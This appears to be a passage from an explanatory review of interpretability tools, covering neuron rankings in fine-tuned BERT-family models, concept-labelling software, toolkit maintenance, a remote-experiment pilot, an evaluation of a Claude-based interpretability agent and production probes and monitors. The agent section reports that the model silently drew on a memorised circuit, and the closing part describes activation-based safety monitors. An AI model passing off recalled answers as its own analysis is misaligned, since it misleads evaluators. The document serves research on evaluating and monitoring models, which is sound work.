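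A neuron ranking is useful here if it can be used to select good inputs for a classifier, even if it explains nothing about BERT. The classifier's accuracy is the right test of whether those inputs are good.

### What fine-tuning moves

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six sentence-level tasks. They ranked each model's neurons for parts of speech before and after fine-tuning, then trained classifiers on the top and bottom 5% (about 500 neurons each). The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the six tasks.

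| Model fine-tuned on | BERT top | BERT bottom | RoBERTa top | RoBERTa bottom | XLNet top | XLNet bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Sentiment | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 60.4 | 95.0 | 35.2 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 84.3 | 94.7 | 10.3 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 95.9 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 95.1 | 88.1 |

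Before fine-tuning, the bottom-ranked neurons had almost as much information about parts of speech as the top-ranked ones. Afterwards this was still true of BERT, but XLNet and RoBERTa had large groups of neurons with much less. Most of the loss was in the upper layers. BERT generally kept its grammatical information up to layer 9, whereas the other two models began to lose it around layer 5, and their top-ranked neurons were in lower layers than before. A ranking made on the original XLNet is therefore unreliable for a fine-tuned version, even though each neuron keeps the same layer and index.

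Durrani and colleagues then removed either the top six or the bottom six layers. On MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top layers and to 61.6% without its bottom layers. BERT's fell from 84.0% to 81.2% without its top layers and to 78.4% without its bottom layers. They argue that RoBERTa keeps its grammatical information in the lower layers, while BERT also has some higher up.

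One of their results fits this poorly. XLNet lost the most grammatical information from its upper layers when fine-tuned on QNLI, so removing its lower layers should have been especially harmful on that task. Removing them lowered XLNet's score by 7.4 points, the same drop as BERT's. Removing the bottom layers also feeds raw embeddings to a layer that was never trained to receive them, which could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to grammar.

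### From neurons to groups of words

Both studies could only find categories that linguists had already defined. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the model's own groupings instead. The program records a vector for each word in a text and repeatedly merges the most similar vectors into groups. People then view each group as a word cloud, with the original sentences available, and judge whether it represents a meaningful concept and whether it would form one together with its neighbours. For example, a group of Hindu names and a group of Muslim names could be merged. If a group matches a part of speech or another standard category, the program suggests that label.

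Six linguists used this system to annotate BERT, producing a dataset of 174 concept labels and 997,195 annotated instances. The group later extended the approach to several other transformers, and NeuroX's project page describes a collection of 39,000 concepts labelled by ChatGPT.

Alam and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to detect sentiment and hate speech, and found separate groups of positive and negative words in the final layers. *NxPlain* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2023) is a web application that uses such groups, or concepts, to explain individual predictions. Users can browse the concepts across a corpus or in one sentence, for instance to check whether a classifier relies on a spurious correlation.

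This approach can reveal categories that nobody thought to label, but people must judge what each group has in common. Annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment found patterns in most sets of sentences from random directions, so a meaningful-looking word cloud is weak evidence by itself. Similar vectors also don't show that the model used the concept in its prediction.

### A toolkit with one main developer

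NeuroX's page lists 32 publications from 2017 to 2025, and every one has Dalvi, Durrani or Sajjad among its authors. This is to be expected because the list is the group's own, and it doesn't rule out use elsewhere. Fourteen people have reported issues in the code repository, and at least eight of them appear to come from outside the project, so other people have tried the library. But no other published package depends on it, and there are few signs that many people rely on it.

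In February 2026, the NeuroX repository had 103 stars, which are roughly bookmarks by GitHub users, and 22 open issues. The package had 28 downloads in a month from PyPI, the standard index of Python packages. That figure is only a rough measure of use, because it includes automated downloads and misses people who copy the code from GitHub. The code was last changed on 4 October 2023, according to Good First Issue's *fdalvi/NeuroX*. Fahim Dalvi made 123 of the 132 recorded changes, so the project depends largely on him. By comparison, TransformerLens had a major release in April 2026 and NNsight had a new version in November.

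The version of NeuroX on PyPI is even older. It was almost four years old in February 2026, so it predates the 2023 paper that describes the library. This probably explains why it lacks the module for control tasks.

Without maintenance, NeuroX may eventually break, because it depends on PyTorch and Hugging Face's transformers, which keep changing. If one of them removes a function that NeuroX calls, the program stops with an error. It is worse if the function still runs but returns something different, as when Hugging Face changed the output format of Llama layers in 2025. NeuroX is less exposed to that kind of change than tools that use hooks, because it gets layer outputs through a documented option.

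The usual remedy is to install the versions that the original study used. This should reproduce an old result on BERT. But a transformers version from 2022 can't load Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024, so anyone running the same analysis on a newer model has to update. If the new ranking looks different, the cause could be the model or the software. Publishing the activations for a few test sentences along with the results would let others check that the extraction still works.

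Users can't pin the version of a service that runs on someone else's computers. In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a free demo in which users could chat with Llama-3-8B, see which features had influenced a word, and strengthen or suppress them. By February 2026, the company had deprecated both the demo and its API. It has published autoencoders for two other Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), but these won't help someone who recorded feature numbers from the demo.

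The demo's documentation is still useful because it describes where the feature labels fall short. Goodfire had Claude write the labels, but Claude struggled with many of the most influential features. These often activate on punctuation or special tokens, where the model has stored information about the context, and Claude described only the token. Suppressing a behaviour also often required changing several similar features, whereas strengthening one was usually enough to produce it.

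### What it takes to save the activations

Saving activations protects a study against later changes in the extraction code, because the ranking methods need only a matrix and a list of labels. The space this takes varies greatly. Dalvi and colleagues used 150,000 words to train their word-labelling classifiers in the redundancy study. With one vector per word, a corpus of that size requires:

| Saved values | Numbers per word | Bytes per number | Total |
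|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer outputs | 9,984 | 4 | 6.0 GB |
| BERT, MLP activations | 36,864 | 4 | 22 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer outputs | 135,168 | 2 | 41 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP activations | 458,752 | 2 | 138 GB |

The first line is 150,000 × 9,984 × 4 bytes, or about 6 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The last line doesn't fit, even though Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by 2026 standards. Keeping only the 300 best BERT neurons for parts of speech would reduce the 6 gigabytes to 180 megabytes, but nobody could then use the file to study a different concept or check the ranking.

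### Sixteen researchers and a shared server

Users of remote services also had trouble transferring activations. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) set up eDIF, a European counterpart to NDIF, the American service for remote NNsight experiments. They tested it between 12 May and 25 June 2025 on a server with eight GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. They selected 16 researchers from seven countries out of 29 applicants, partly for their experience with interpretability.

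The participants most often used activation patching and the logit lens. They rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and many preferred NNsight to alternatives such as TransformerLens, mainly because it can run experiments remotely. Requests rose to over 700 in one day near the end. The complaints were about freezes, interrupted runs and activation downloads that took up to 30 minutes. At 60 megabytes per second, the 41 gigabytes of Llama layer outputs in the table would take more than 11 minutes to download.

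The service offered a 70-billion-parameter model, but participants mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had suspected that engineering difficulties partly explained why researchers study small models. The pilot suggests that better access alone may not change this quickly. However, the large model needed five of the eight GPUs, and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed.

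About half of the users estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one participant reported more than 50%. These figures would fit a group of six respondents (three, two and one), as would the 83.3% who had partly integrated the tools into their research. Heithoff and colleagues don't report the number of respondents but acknowledge that few people gave feedback. There was also no comparison group, so the time savings are only rough estimates from a few volunteers.

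The pilot measured satisfaction with the tools but did not test whether people drew correct conclusions from them. One way to test this would be to give some participants neuron labels from a trained model and others labels from a randomised one, then compare how much they trust the labels. All participants in the pilot gave no-code interfaces the top score for their potential to help newcomers, but some warned that hiding the details could make results harder to reproduce and interpret.

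### When an AI agent runs the tools

Researchers have also begun to give these tools to AI agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, tested how well an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 could explain the parts of circuits that other researchers had already found. Most of these parts were attention heads, the units of an attention block that each select earlier positions and copy information from them. One circuit, for instance, lets GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

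The agent could run activation patching and the logit lens, look at attention patterns, and write new prompts. In each round it examined the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to a description in the original paper. The agent made 6,382 tool calls over six circuits, an average of 14.2 per component.

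Its explanations agreed with the published ones fairly often, but no more consistently than those of a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once. The scoring was also lenient in places. One circuit has only two groups of components, so even an empty description would match the right one about half the time.

The published explanations weren't always a good standard either. An earlier paper described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 passages of ordinary text, that head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with this label would lose points for a reasonable answer.

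Memorisation was a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the "Mary and John" circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and their functions. During the experiments, its output never mentioned recognising the circuit, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so a user would have had to test for memorisation to notice it. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit.

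To see how far the results depended on evidence, the researchers mixed real measurements with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance dropped substantially when the noise level α exceeded 0.7, so Claude wasn't only reciting from memory. At lower levels performance barely changed, which could mean that Claude analysed the circuits correctly despite the noise or that it relied on memory. Newer models are more capable, but they may also have learned more published circuits, so better scores on famous examples won't show whether a model is analysing a circuit or remembering it.

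The study therefore proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where a head looks, and separately those that determine what it writes, and averaged the two changes in output to get a distance. For a head whose average distance is *a* to the others in its group and *b* to the nearest other group, the score is

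(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.25, this is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. On five circuits, the average score over all heads was between 0.02 and 0.21 for the human researchers' groups, between −0.13 and 0.07 for the agent's groups, and between −0.28 and −0.18 for random groups. The agent found some real structure, but usually less than the researchers did.

It is hard for an agent to get a good score by recalling a label, but the score measures only how the heads are grouped. An agent that grouped the heads correctly but described their function wrongly would score the same as one that got both right. The human score of 0.02 also suggests that heads with the same published description may not be interchangeable.

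### Probes and monitors in production

Companies have started to use some of these methods in products. In October 2025, Goodfire reported that the Japanese technology company Rakuten had deployed probes to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. Rakuten wanted to filter out this information before any further processing. For privacy reasons, the developers had to train the probes on invented messages, but the probes had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

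Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. A sparse autoencoder turns the output of layer 12 into 32,768 features, and a classifier made of many decision trees uses these features to label every token.

Probes on features generalised better from invented to real messages than probes on the raw activations. This surprised Goodfire, because most earlier comparisons had found no such advantage. The company suggests several reasons, including the Japanese text and a smaller autoencoder than usual. In tests on English alone, probes on the raw activations did better.

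The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the developers prompted the same Llama model to find personal information. Goodfire takes this as a sign that models contain information that is hard to get out by prompting. That may be true, but only the probe had learned from labelled examples. A better comparison is DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the developers fine-tuned on the same task. It found as many items as the probe when only exact matches counted, and more when marking half of an item's tokens was enough. Training on the task, rather than access to the activations, may therefore account for much of the improvement.

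Cost is a stronger argument for the probe. It was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 at similar accuracy, though Goodfire gives the lower figure as 15 in a shorter announcement. Once the Llama model is running, adding a probe for another kind of information costs very little and leaves the existing probes unchanged. Rakuten can benefit without knowing why the probe works. Goodfire says the features the probe relies on are very interpretable, but doesn't report those results.

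Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method meant to get more than a yes-or-no answer from activations. One copy of Claude learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained most of the activation's information. The description could still mislead a human reader, since the two models might come to use a phrase in a way that people don't. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

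Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, Jack Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team is putting less effort into explaining neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and more into safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It doesn't yet consider the translation tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
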